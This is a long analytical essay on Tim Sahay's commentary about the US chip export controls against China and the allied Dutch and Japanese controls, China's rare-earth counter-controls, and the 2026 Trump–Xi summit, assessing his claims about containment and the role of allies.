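# Tim Sahay on US chip export controls and the US–China chip war

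## Who Tim Sahay is and what the chip controls restrict

Tim Sahay writes on geopolitics, industrial policy and climate. He co-directs the Net Zero Industrial Policy Lab at Johns Hopkins University and writes The Polycrisis, a monthly column at the journal Phenomenal World, with Kate Mackenzie, a former *Financial Times* journalist. He held both roles in March 2026, according to the author note to Draudt-Véjares and Sahay (2026), *The Iran War Is Also Now a Semiconductor Problem*. Sahay and Mackenzie also produce a newsletter, the Polycrisis Dispatch, and a podcast. Earlier, according to the think tank Common Wealth, he was a senior policy manager at the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of trade unions and climate and environmental justice groups.

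On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the tools for making them. It used export controls, which forbid selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Six days later Phenomenal World (2022) published the first discussion in the Polycrisis column, on commodities, supply chains and climate. Sahay and Mackenzie have since treated these controls as one front in an "economic war", by which they mean the use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls to weaken a rival state.

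They have never given the controls an essay of their own. What Sahay has to say about them sits in passages, sometimes single sentences, of texts on larger subjects:

- 9 November 2022: Phenomenal World's *A New Non-Alignment* (2022), an essay on India, Brazil and Indonesia between the great powers, spends one sentence on the new controls. The journal lists it among Sahay's texts.
- 5 May 2023: Phenomenal World's *The End of the Cold Peace* (2023), a Polycrisis essay on Korea and Asian security, has a paragraph on what Washington asks of its allies.
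- 15 September 2023: Phenomenal World's *Trading Order* (2023), on world trade, refers once to the "US chips embargo against China".
- May 2024: Sahay, Jeong and Allan (2024), in *South Korea's promise and pitfalls in the cold war clean energy race*, devote a subsection to Korea's place in the "US-China chip war". Mackenzie is not an author.
- 6 September 2024: Sahay and Mackenzie (2024), in *Geometry of Fear*, a Dispatch, discuss the controls as one of several takeaways from a US–China meeting in Beijing.
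- December 2024: in Grist's *US-China trade war is holding back climate progress*, Sahay answers questions about the trade war and the climate.
- 21 October 2025: Mackenzie and Sahay (2025), in *China's 'all of the above'*, another Dispatch, set Chinese export rules beside American ones.
- 12 June 2026: Sahay and Mackenzie (2026), in *The Beijing Pivot*, look back on "years of chip wars" after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

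*Mercantilist Deals of the Great Powers* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2023) is marginally relevant because it discusses export controls in general and does not mention chips.

Sahay has co-written two pieces devoted to chips, both for the Carnegie Endowment, but they focus on electricity. *Korea Clean Chip Strategy* (Draudt-Véjares, Jeong and Sahay, 2025) connects clean power to Korea's lead in semiconductors, and the March 2026 commentary revisits that connection after war closed the Strait of Hormuz. They are relevant here mainly because they describe where the world's memory chips come from.

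### How an advanced chip comes about

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, first design the chip, deciding what it should compute and how its tens of billions of transistors connect. That is too many to arrange by hand, so the engineers use software that turns a description of the circuit into a physical layout and checks it for errors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of this software. A third large supplier, owned by Germany's Siemens, grew out of an American company.

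Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its layouts to another company's fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and measure the result. This cycle repeats for months. Nearly every company that designs the most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the computing, has them made by TSMC in Taiwan. University of Navarra's *The 'Ramaggedon'* calls this a monopoly, but that slightly overstates it because Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs.

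Printing the pattern, called lithography, is the tightest bottleneck in the chain. The machine projects light in the shape of the circuit onto the silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, while in DUV it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. A fab without EUV can still print finer lines than one DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, but every extra pass takes time and ruins more chips. The machines for depositing, etching and measuring come largely from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

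An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. The usual working memory is called DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks several DRAM chips and sits beside the processor. It is expensive to make because it uses roughly twice as much silicon per gigabyte as standard memory, according to CEPA's *Korea Rivals Taiwan in Chip Prowess*. Draudt-Véjares and Sahay put the joint share of the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix at 80 percent of HBM and nearly 70 percent of DRAM. The American firm Micron is the only other large producer.

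The Carnegie commentary adds Korea's energy supply, a dependence that chip analysts tend to overlook. Korea imports about 70 percent of its crude oil from the Middle East, and the chip complex under construction at Yongin will need 16 gigawatts of power, about 17 percent of the country's peak demand. Draudt-Véjares and Sahay call the energy supply another "strategic chokepoint", a stage so concentrated that whoever controls it can cut others off.

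China has firms at most of these stages. They design capable chips and run many fabs, but in 2022 their most advanced products depended on foreign software, tools or fabs. A legal commentary, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips*, bases its account of the October 2022 controls on the facts that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States and that China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

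### What the October 2022 controls forbid

The rule required a licence for a finished chip only if the chip reached thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave fast chips idle.

The processing score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then its leading AI chip, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, equal to the A100's interconnect speed.

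Gregory C. Allen, an analyst of chip policy, told Congress that according to his government sources, officials set the thresholds knowing they would stop the A100 and the forthcoming H100. They inferred that Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need the usual several years to design a chip for China that exceeded only one of the two thresholds. Nvidia took about a month to produce the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which made it legal to sell in China.

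Toolmakers face a different test, which turns on what the buyer's factory produces. American suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese fab that makes any of the following:

- logic chips of the 14 or 16 nanometre generation or finer, with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer
- flash memory, the kind that stores files, with 128 or more layers.

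A fab making older chips for cars and washing machines could still buy most equipment. In practice, the line between older and advanced chipmaking is blurry, because many of the same machines can be used for both.

The rule covers people as well as goods. "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, may not support the development or production of such chips in China without a licence, even when no American product changes hands. This did immediate harm because chipmaking tools need constant adjustment and repair, and American toolmakers had engineers doing that work inside Chinese fabs.

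The Foreign Direct Product Rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around these controls by having chips made elsewhere. It extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology or tools. The rule dates from 1959, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Mackenzie and Sahay write that the first Trump administration applied it to one company, the telecoms firm Huawei, and the Biden administration then applied it much more broadly to Chinese chip customers.

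Suppose Chinese engineers at a Shanghai start-up design an AI processor that beats the A100 on both measures, and the start-up orders ten thousand of them from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The chips would go from Taiwan to Shanghai without passing through the United States, but TSMC would still have to ask three questions.

1. Does the chip reach the thresholds? It does.
2. Did US technology or software produce it, directly or through the equipment in the plant? Yes again, since the fab etches and inspects its wafers with American machines.
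3. Is it going to China? Yes.

So TSMC needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, which by default refuses licences when the customer is a Chinese company. If a German company had designed the same chip for its own use in Germany, the third answer would have been no and the 2022 rule would not have applied. Taiwanese law plays no part in this. TSMC complies because breaking the rule would risk its access to the American tools and software it needs to run a leading fab.

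The United States could not as easily dictate what ASML or Tokyo Electron sold to China, so it relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls on those companies' tools.

### Closing the gaps in 2023 and 2024

Henshall (2023) reported in *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* that the Biden administration tightened the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 17 October 2023. The new rule dropped the interconnect test, a weakness the A800 had exposed, and so banned that chip too. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, to stop companies from evading the rule by splitting one banned chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had weak processing but very fast memory. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that when the government draws lines, "new chips get created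 right below those lines". On 2 December 2024 the administration restricted sales of HBM itself and of more kinds of tools, and added 140 companies and other entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. GZERO Media reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called these the "strongest controls ever".

### What the United States said it wanted

The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to run surveillance that violates human rights.

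Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had put the aim more broadly in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out. He said that the United States had previously worked on a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He no longer thought this was enough for technologies as basic as advanced chips, and said the country should now keep "as large a lead as possible". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* opens its history of the controls with those words. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he said he saw keeping on top of semiconductor export controls as one of his own responsibilities.

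Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves as the best American chips do, and the gap stays at about two generations. The October 2022 limit was fixed, so each new Nvidia chip widened the gap between what American and Chinese laboratories could buy, without further action by officials. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* adds that this approach gave less weight to an old principle of export control, that there is little point in withholding what a buyer can get elsewhere. The second Trump administration revived that principle, arguing that a fixed limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and in January 2026 it eased the controls on some advanced chips.

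CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* finds three purposes behind the 2022 and 2023 rules: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to keep it from obtaining or making alternatives, and to limit the damage to US firms by letting them keep selling China less advanced products. The second purpose is hard to reconcile with a narrowly military aim, because the chips that simulate warheads can also train chatbots and design car batteries, and a country that cannot make them lacks them for civilian uses too. The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) open their account of the dispute by saying that in October 2022 the United States "dropped an economic bomb on China".

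## Why Sahay calls the controls containment, and how far allies went along

Sahay had worked out most of this argument before the chip controls existed. *Non-alignment* (Sahay, 2022), an essay for the French journal GREEN, explained why India, Brazil and Indonesia stayed neutral when the West imposed sanctions on Russia. It came out in September, a month before the US rules. When Phenomenal World republished it on 9 November as *A New Non-Alignment*, it included a new sentence saying that in October the United States "escalated its containment of China" by restricting chips. Sahay alone signed the September version, but in 2023 he and Mackenzie called the piece "our inaugural essay", so it seems fair to credit the added sentence to both of them and the rest of the argument to him.

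Sahay's argument starts from chokepoints, the places where a government can cut a network. In the years after 11 September 2001, he writes, American agencies built a "Panopticon" (a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate) over the networks of world trade. The Treasury watched payments, the National Security Agency watched the internet, and the Commerce Department's export control list amounted to a map of supply chains. Seeing the networks this well also let the government find their chokepoints. Sahay places the key ones in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and says the group's hard power comes from its command of technology.

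After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 demonstrated its economic power by freezing the Russian central bank's assets and cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the system banks use to exchange payment messages. It then stopped exports of high technology and aircraft parts, and tried to block chips from Korea and Taiwan because weapons need them. Sahay turns to China at the end of his paragraph on these sanctions, as the next use of the same power.

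The comparison is right about methods, since Washington used the Foreign Direct Product Rule against both Russia and China, but the politics were quite different. Dozens of governments responded within weeks after Russia invaded a neighbour. Against China, the United States moved first and alone, with no invasion to rally other governments. Sahay's account of G7 command over chips also fits the industry badly, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands hold three of its tightest chokepoints and none of them belongs to the G7. The G7's command therefore depends on how far Washington can get other governments to go along.

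### What neutral countries can ask for

Sahay expects countries without this technology to gain from the fight over it, because Washington and Europe want India, Brazil and Indonesia on their side, while all three can also trade with China and Russia. They can threaten to walk away, and "threats to exit, as any bargainer knows, confer power". Sahay says they ask for technologies that the G7 guards in return for cooperation, including chips, fighter jets, submarines and 5G networks.

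His best example is the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Its refinery at Jamnagar bought Russian crude and sold diesel to the West, yet Western firms kept supplying Reliance with green technology, including a Danish design for machines that make hydrogen. Indonesia gained leverage by banning exports of raw nickel, and Chinese companies then brought in the process for refining it to battery grade. But this leverage had limits, and Sahay notes that Indonesia dropped a purchase of Russian fighter jets after the United States threatened to sanction buyers of Russian weapons.

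None of these deals transferred chip technology. India came closest in June 2023, when Micron announced a plant in Gujarat during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit to Washington. The plant assembles and tests chips that Micron makes elsewhere, which is easier than making them, and Indian governments agreed to pay about 70 percent of the cost.

Sahay also overstates the weight of the neutral countries. He writes that eight of them will have three-quarters of the world's population by 2030. In 2022 they had about 45 percent, and that includes China, which is a party to the dispute. The other seven had about 27 percent.

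In his 2022 essay, Sahay thought developing countries would "probably" say yes if the West asked them to help contain China. They would probably refuse only if the request covered Russia too.

### Containment or a narrow security control

Containment was the American policy, from 1947 on, of trying to stop the Soviet Union from extending its power while avoiding war with it. As part of this policy, the United States and its allies agreed, through a committee called CoCom, on goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Applied to China today, containment would mean holding down the country's overall power, including its economic growth. A narrow security control aims only to keep particular goods out of weapons, leaving the rest of the economy free to develop.

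Sahay came closest to defining containment himself in *Defining Bidenomics*, an interview in which Denvir (2023) asked him and two others about the "new Cold War". He said American policymakers believe that technology drives China's growth and that China can only "copy, acquire, or steal" it. If both beliefs were true, denying China high-end technology would hold back its growth, and Sahay says containment has taken this form. He doubts both beliefs, because he thinks China has grown mainly through domestic investment in older technologies, along with booms in real estate and logistics, and that its scientists are near or past the American frontier in many sectors.

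Washington rejects the word "containment". Sullivan described the controls as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. In an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, he called the measures tailored, said they concerned a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily, and denied that they were a "technology blockade". *Chip War* author Chris Miller wrote in a column reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG that the accuracy of "small yard, high fence" was always debatable because these chips are so central to AI.

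The rules hit civilian buyers, but this does little to settle whether Sahay or Sullivan is right. We would expect it if Sahay were right, though American officials argue that China's army can obtain whatever a Chinese company buys, so even a purely military control would have to cover everyone.

The scope of the list is more informative. A government bent on containing China would keep extending it to ordinary chips and other growth industries. The list grew long, but most of it covers the advanced end of one industry. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the European Union's security institute (EUISS), includes design software and "many other inputs", along with chips and chipmaking tools, in the "freeze" that Biden left behind. Older chips remained largely unrestricted, and Phenomenal World's own *Trading Order* notes that US–China trade hit a record in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with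 containment of the whole economy.

Whether the controls are containment depends on how officials define success. Controls aimed at weapons succeed if certain weapons don't get built, whereas containment succeeds if the gap between the two countries is wide. Sullivan's "as large a lead as possible" describes such a gap. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had already told CNBC in 2021 that slowing China's rate of innovation would require working with Europe. The National Security Strategy, published by the White House five days after the chip rules and quoted by the German think tank DGAP, describes the problem as China's "capacity to reshape the international order", which is much broader than its weapons.

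On this evidence, "containment" is a fair name for what Washington was doing in advanced chips but an exaggeration for its economic policy towards China as a whole. The column itself is inconsistent on this point. Its review of the year, *A Year in Crises* (Phenomenal World, 2023), dates the start of an "economic war against China" to 7 October 2022, then gives the aim of the controls as restraining China's military modernisation, which is Washington's own account. Later it attributes to Beijing the view that the United States wants to prevent China's future growth.

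### What the 2023 essays have on allies

CoCom worked only as well as its members kept to its lists, and people who disagree about China agree that the chip controls have the same weakness. The introduction to a collection of essays on the October rules warns that the policy will most likely backfire if Japanese, Dutch, Korean or other firms fill the gap that American ones leave. US companies would then lose their Chinese sales for "only a fleeting national security benefit" (Republic of Agora, 2023). Hinrich Foundation (2025) argues from a hawkish position that the existing measures will probably fall short and that an airtight blockade "requires allies".

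*A New Non-Alignment* had already explained why allies might hesitate. It called Germany, Korea and Japan the most exposed countries because their industrial firms feared losing export markets, and noted that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had just visited China with the heads of BASF and Volkswagen. It did not include the Netherlands, whose cooperation the chip controls needed most.

The column returned to allies three times in the spring of 2023, and chips take up very little of what it wrote.

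*Mercantilist Deals of the Great Powers*, from 6 April, mentions neither chips nor ASML. In it, Mackenzie and Sahay borrow a distinction from Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment between "restrictionists", who want to cut technology ties with China broadly, and "cooperationists", who think this impossible or too costly. They find the cooperationists stronger in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had just said that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest. She wanted to "derisk" instead, for example by controlling European investment in Chinese AI and biotech. Scholz and Emmanuel Macron resisted even some of this, since Volkswagen, BASF, Alstom and Airbus stood to lose Chinese customers. German firms were nonetheless happy to depend less on Chinese suppliers. In a survey of about 4,000 of them that the newsletter cites, four out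 of five wanted to import less from China.

The 5 May essay on South Korea in Phenomenal World deals with the chip controls most directly. It says the controls "cannot work" without the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies make lithography equipment, and adds, "That support was won, somehow," without explaining how. It also explains why "small yard, high fence" sounds too tidy in Asia, where factories in several countries pass parts back and forth on tight schedules, so a ban on one product disrupts many others.

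Korea faced its own dilemma when Beijing threatened to ban memory chips from the American firm Micron. The White House reportedly wanted Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to take over Micron's Chinese customers. The ban took partial effect on 21 May, two weeks after the essay's date, when China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, although the essay says it never took effect.

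The essay leaves out the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, which matter more to Korea's position than Micron does. These plants make a large share of both firms' memory chips and need American tools, so Seoul focused on getting exemptions. Washington gave the two companies a one-year waiver in October 2022 and an open-ended one a year later, then replaced it with annual licences for 2026. The firms can now keep their Chinese plants running only as long as Washington renews its permission.

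Phenomenal World's *A New Foreign Policy* (18 May 2023) is about the Brookings speech in which Sullivan set out what commentators called a "New Washington Consensus" of subsidies and industrial policy. Jain Family Institute's *The Polycrisis in the news* credits it to Sahay and Mackenzie. Its one sentence on the chip controls says that the United States, having learned from leaks in the Russia sanctions, was negotiating export controls with "Japan and other allies". The article doesn't mention ASML, the Netherlands or Sullivan's defence of the controls in the same speech, so Sahay and Mackenzie missed their best opportunity to answer him.

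The essay offers a useful way to judge allies by distinguishing dominance, the ability to prevail, from hegemony, the willingness of others to follow "under constraint". By this definition of hegemony, an ally that complains but complies is still following.

### What Japan and the Netherlands did

The Dutch government, under American pressure, had withheld a licence for ASML to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, but ASML still sold DUV machines there. In late January 2023, Dutch, Japanese and American officials reached an understanding in Washington to restrict more tools. They published no text, and each government wrote its own rules.

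| In force from | Government | Tools that need an export licence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types, for cleaning silicon, depositing films, heating, printing, etching and inspecting |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion DUV machines (the NXT:2000i and later), and some deposition tools |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
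| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection tools |

Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets them print finer lines than other DUV machines. They are the best lithography machines a Chinese fab can hope to buy without EUV. Only four of Japan's 23 items concern lithography, so the Korea essay understates Japan's contribution, much of which involved lesser-known steps before and after printing.

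*Studying geopolitics through the global chip wars*, a Blavatnik School of Government teaching case, stresses that neither government named China and describes the controls that followed nearly a year of talks as limited. Japan requires a licence for every destination but makes the procedure easier for 42 friendly ones. China isn't among them, so the effect is much the same as naming it but causes less offence.

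Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* attributes the "somehow" to heavy American pressure, which Washington had the means to apply. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Japanese tools also contain American parts, so the United States could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to control such machines itself. In December 2024 it extended that rule to more foreign-made tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Tools from Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. Adopting its own controls was therefore a way for an ally to keep making its own export decisions.

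The column later made this point more generally. Phenomenal World's *Conscious Uncoupling* (2026), which doesn't mention chips, adopts the historian Nicholas Mulder's argument that American economic pressure works better on allies than on adversaries, because allies depend on the United States for trade, finance and security.

The 2023 lists, with the later Dutch additions, were still the basis of both countries' policy going into 2026. Washington kept asking for more, and in late 2024 it wanted Japan to restrict photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chip patterns are printed on. Japanese firms dominate the photoresist market. According to International Intrigue's *America's next top alliance*, Japan and the Netherlands also joined South Korea at the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

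### Does allied reluctance sink the policy?

Sahay never lays out his case about allies in one place. Put together from the essays and the Denvir interview, where he warned that technological decoupling "could drive away American allies", it goes roughly like this:

1. The controls fail unless allies restrict their own firms.
2. Those firms earn a great deal in China.
3. Their governments will therefore resist.
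4. So the controls will fail.

As shown above, there is agreement that the controls need allies. The money at stake is also substantial. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 49 percent in the first half of 2024.

But those figures also show a flaw in the argument, because ASML's sales in China rose steeply while the Dutch government was restricting them. Chinese fabs rushed to take delivery before the rules tightened, and they bought large numbers of older machines that needed no licence. A government that restricts only the best tools can satisfy Washington without ruining its companies, at least for some years. Heavy earnings in China gave the Dutch and Japanese governments a reason to keep their lists of restricted tools short and to take their time. They did both, but they didn't refuse to impose controls.

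*A Year in Crises* comes close to conceding this. In a list of "what we got right and wrong", Sahay and Mackenzie recall expecting the chip controls to provoke a "furious response" from Beijing and from American allies in East Asia and Europe. They don't say whether the forecast was right. It was wrong about the allies, since the two allied governments that mattered most had adopted controls by the time the review appeared.

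Allied reluctance delayed the controls and left gaps in them, but did not make them impossible. The Dutch rules came almost eleven months after the American ones. ASML could keep shipping its newer immersion machines to China in the meantime, and existing licences let it continue until the end of 2023.

The argument is much stronger when applied to Washington's broader demand, beyond limits on chip tools, that allies reduce their dependence on China across the board. Europe declined to do so. In *The Beijing Pivot*, Sahay and Mackenzie count the failure to win other countries over to an anti-China stance among the reasons for Trump's turn towards Beijing, and note that Europe had rejected the language of decoupling in 2022–23. *Conscious Uncoupling* reports more recently that the leaders of France, Ireland, Britain and Canada all went to Beijing between December 2025 and January 2026 to seek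 trade deals. Canada, which had matched Biden's 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, agreed to let in 49,000 a year without it. The essay suggests that Japan may be an exception, because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stayed close to Trump and quarrelled with China over Taiwan.

So the same government can restrict lithography machines and court Chinese investment without contradicting itself. Chip tools are a short list of goods made by a handful of companies, they have a plausible military use, and the US has strong leverage when it asks allies to restrict them. The car, chemical and aircraft industries employ far more people, and there is no comparable security case for giving up their sales to China.

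In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of management decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, citing problems of corporate governance. Nexperia makes basic chips found in every car, according to Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, so the intervention had nothing to do with keeping advanced tools out of China. A journalist who read the Dutch court documents explained on the Sinica Podcast that American officials had been pressing The Hague to remove the company's Chinese management. Within weeks China had stopped exports of Nexperia chips packaged at the company's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers were warning of shortages. In November the Dutch government suspended its order but kept its licensing of lithography machines in place.

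## China's counter-controls and the claim that the US cannot win

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Gallium is used in chips for radar and phone networks, and germanium in infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable. China produces 98 percent of the world's gallium and 94 percent of its germanium, according to EUISS. Because China was a buyer of advanced chips and could not retaliate by withholding them, it restricted materials further up the supply chain.

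In December 2023 China banned exports of technology for processing rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Several countries mine them, but separating them is hard because they are so chemically alike that a refinery has to pass the mixture through hundreds of tanks of solvent. China does more than 90 percent of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The ban makes it harder for anyone else to learn how to refine them.

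China's next two steps came within days of American ones. On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric cars and missiles from weakening in heat. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, and European companies found that only about half of applications succeeded.

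On 9 October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad. It paused these measures a month later, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

| Date | China's measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2023 | Ban on exporting technology for processing rare earths | In force |
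| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | On hold since November 2025, now until 27 January 2027; the ban on sales to the US military stands |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for some battery, graphite and diamond products, and for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | On hold since November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |

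Both pauses were initially for a year, but in November 2026 Beijing renewed each for only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report.

### The 0.1 percent rule

Mackenzie and Sahay wrote about the October measures in their Dispatch of 21 October 2025, before the measures were due to take effect. The most ambitious one would require a company outside China to get a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value.

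Suppose a German factory makes a set of magnets for a drone motor and sells it to an American drone maker for $5. The magnets contain 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 10 percent of the price. The threshold is 0.1 percent, which here is half a cent, so the German firm would have to apply to China's Commerce Ministry, name the American buyer and explain what the magnets were for. If the buyer were a foreign military, the ministry would normally refuse.

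Mackenzie and Sahay overstate the rule's reach when they say that it covers "almost every phone, battery, drone, fighter jet". The threshold for an $800 phone would be 80 cents, but a phone contains at most about a gram of rare earths, worth a few cents. Lithium batteries contain almost none. CSIS's paper on the rule described it as a control on magnets, not on every product that contains one. The rule would still have affected phone makers through their magnet suppliers.

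The Dispatch also leaves out the part of the rule that concerns chips most directly. China said it would review case by case any application where the rare earths would help make logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. American officials had set very similar thresholds in their October 2022 controls on Chinese fabs.

Mackenzie and Sahay write that China's actions "almost mirror" the American use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with US technology. The 0.1 percent test is closer to another American rule, based on how much controlled US content a foreign product contains. That rule allows up to 25 percent for most goods going to China, so the Chinese version was 250 times stricter. A second part of the October rule did mirror the Foreign Direct Product Rule, because it covered magnets made abroad with Chinese processing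 technology. China also copied the American ban on help from "US persons" by forbidding its citizens to work on rare earth projects abroad without permission.

The Dispatch explains China's export controls as retaliation for US tariffs and an attempt to scare the Trump administration before the two presidents met. It also adopts the view of Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, who thinks Beijing has been building a permanent export control system with three goals: gaining leverage over other countries, keeping China's lead in technologies such as electric car batteries while its companies build factories abroad, and protecting national security by controlling goods that an adversary's army could use.

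Mackenzie and Sahay think people have paid too little attention to the goal of keeping a technological lead. They believe China's strength lies as much in its know-how and connected supply chains as in its metals, and that the new controls protect "its entire tech and industrial landscape". They connect this with reports that the next five-year plan would upgrade every industry and give up none, not even light manufacturing.

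China's later actions only partly support their view that Beijing mainly wanted to protect its industrial base. Within a month of announcing the October measures, Beijing suspended the new limits on battery and rare earth technology in exchange for American concessions, which looks more like bargaining. The 2023 ban on exporting processing technology fits their view much better, since China has kept it through every truce.

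### The argument of "The Beijing Pivot"

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with a group of American chief executives. The two governments promised "strategic stability" and set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the White House, China also agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods until 2028. In "The Beijing Pivot", published on 12 June, Sahay and Mackenzie call this a "capitulation" by the United States and the end of a decade of economic hostility.

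Sahay and Mackenzie give three reasons why they think the United States cannot win. First, other countries would not join an anti-China front, and Trump's tariffs pushed many of them towards Beijing. Second, the United States cannot replace Chinese rare earths quickly, because China spent decades training engineers and building refineries, and "you can't print molecules". Third, they draw on the sanctions historian Nicholas Mulder, who argues that Washington had a near-monopoly on economic weapons for decades, but that China has now used rare earths, and Iran the Strait of Hormuz, to hurt the American economy and wear down support for confrontation. Sahay and Mackenzie conclude that the people Jon Bateman calls "restrictionists" have lost, because the United States "lacks the power to actually win the economic war it started".

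The point about allies holds for a broad front against China but not for chip tools, where the Dutch and Japanese did adopt controls. The point about rare earths is the strongest of the three. American aerospace and defence firms ran short of yttrium soon after China began requiring export licences in April 2025, and nobody can build a mine, a refinery and a magnet plant in a year or two. But this shows only that the United States can't win soon. Sahay and Mackenzie also write that China wound these controls back when Trump retreated on tariffs, but China only eased the supply and kept the licensing system, so it can slow exports again without a new rule.

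Mulder's point supports a different conclusion from theirs. If several countries can now do each other serious economic harm, the likely result is a stalemate in which neither side can push the other very far. China can interrupt the supply of magnets to American factories, and the United States and its allies can still keep EUV machines out of Chinese fabs.

"The Beijing Pivot" also leaves out a group when it sorts everyone into restrictionists, who want a broad break with China, and cooperationists. Bateman's 2022 report had a third group, the centrists, who want tight limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. The defeat of broad decoupling is not a defeat for a centrist, such as an official who would happily sell China soybeans and aircraft but not AI chips.

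The summit fits this better than it fits a general surrender. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods". This seems to exclude advanced semiconductors and export controls. She calls the summit's result managed rivalry.

### What Washington gave up

Even so, the US did retreat in 2025, including on chips. In April, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, the chip designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In late May, it restricted sales of chip design software to China. European industry sources told EUISS in June that a large expansion of controls on ASML was imminent. It might have included a halt to servicing machines already in Chinese fabs, which would have taken some of them out of production.

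Then American factories began to run short of magnets. By the middle of July, Washington had lifted the software restrictions and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and it later asked for 15 percent of the revenue. It did not impose the wider controls on ASML. After the October rule and the meeting in South Korea, Trump cut tariffs and postponed the Affiliates Rule, which had extended the US trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

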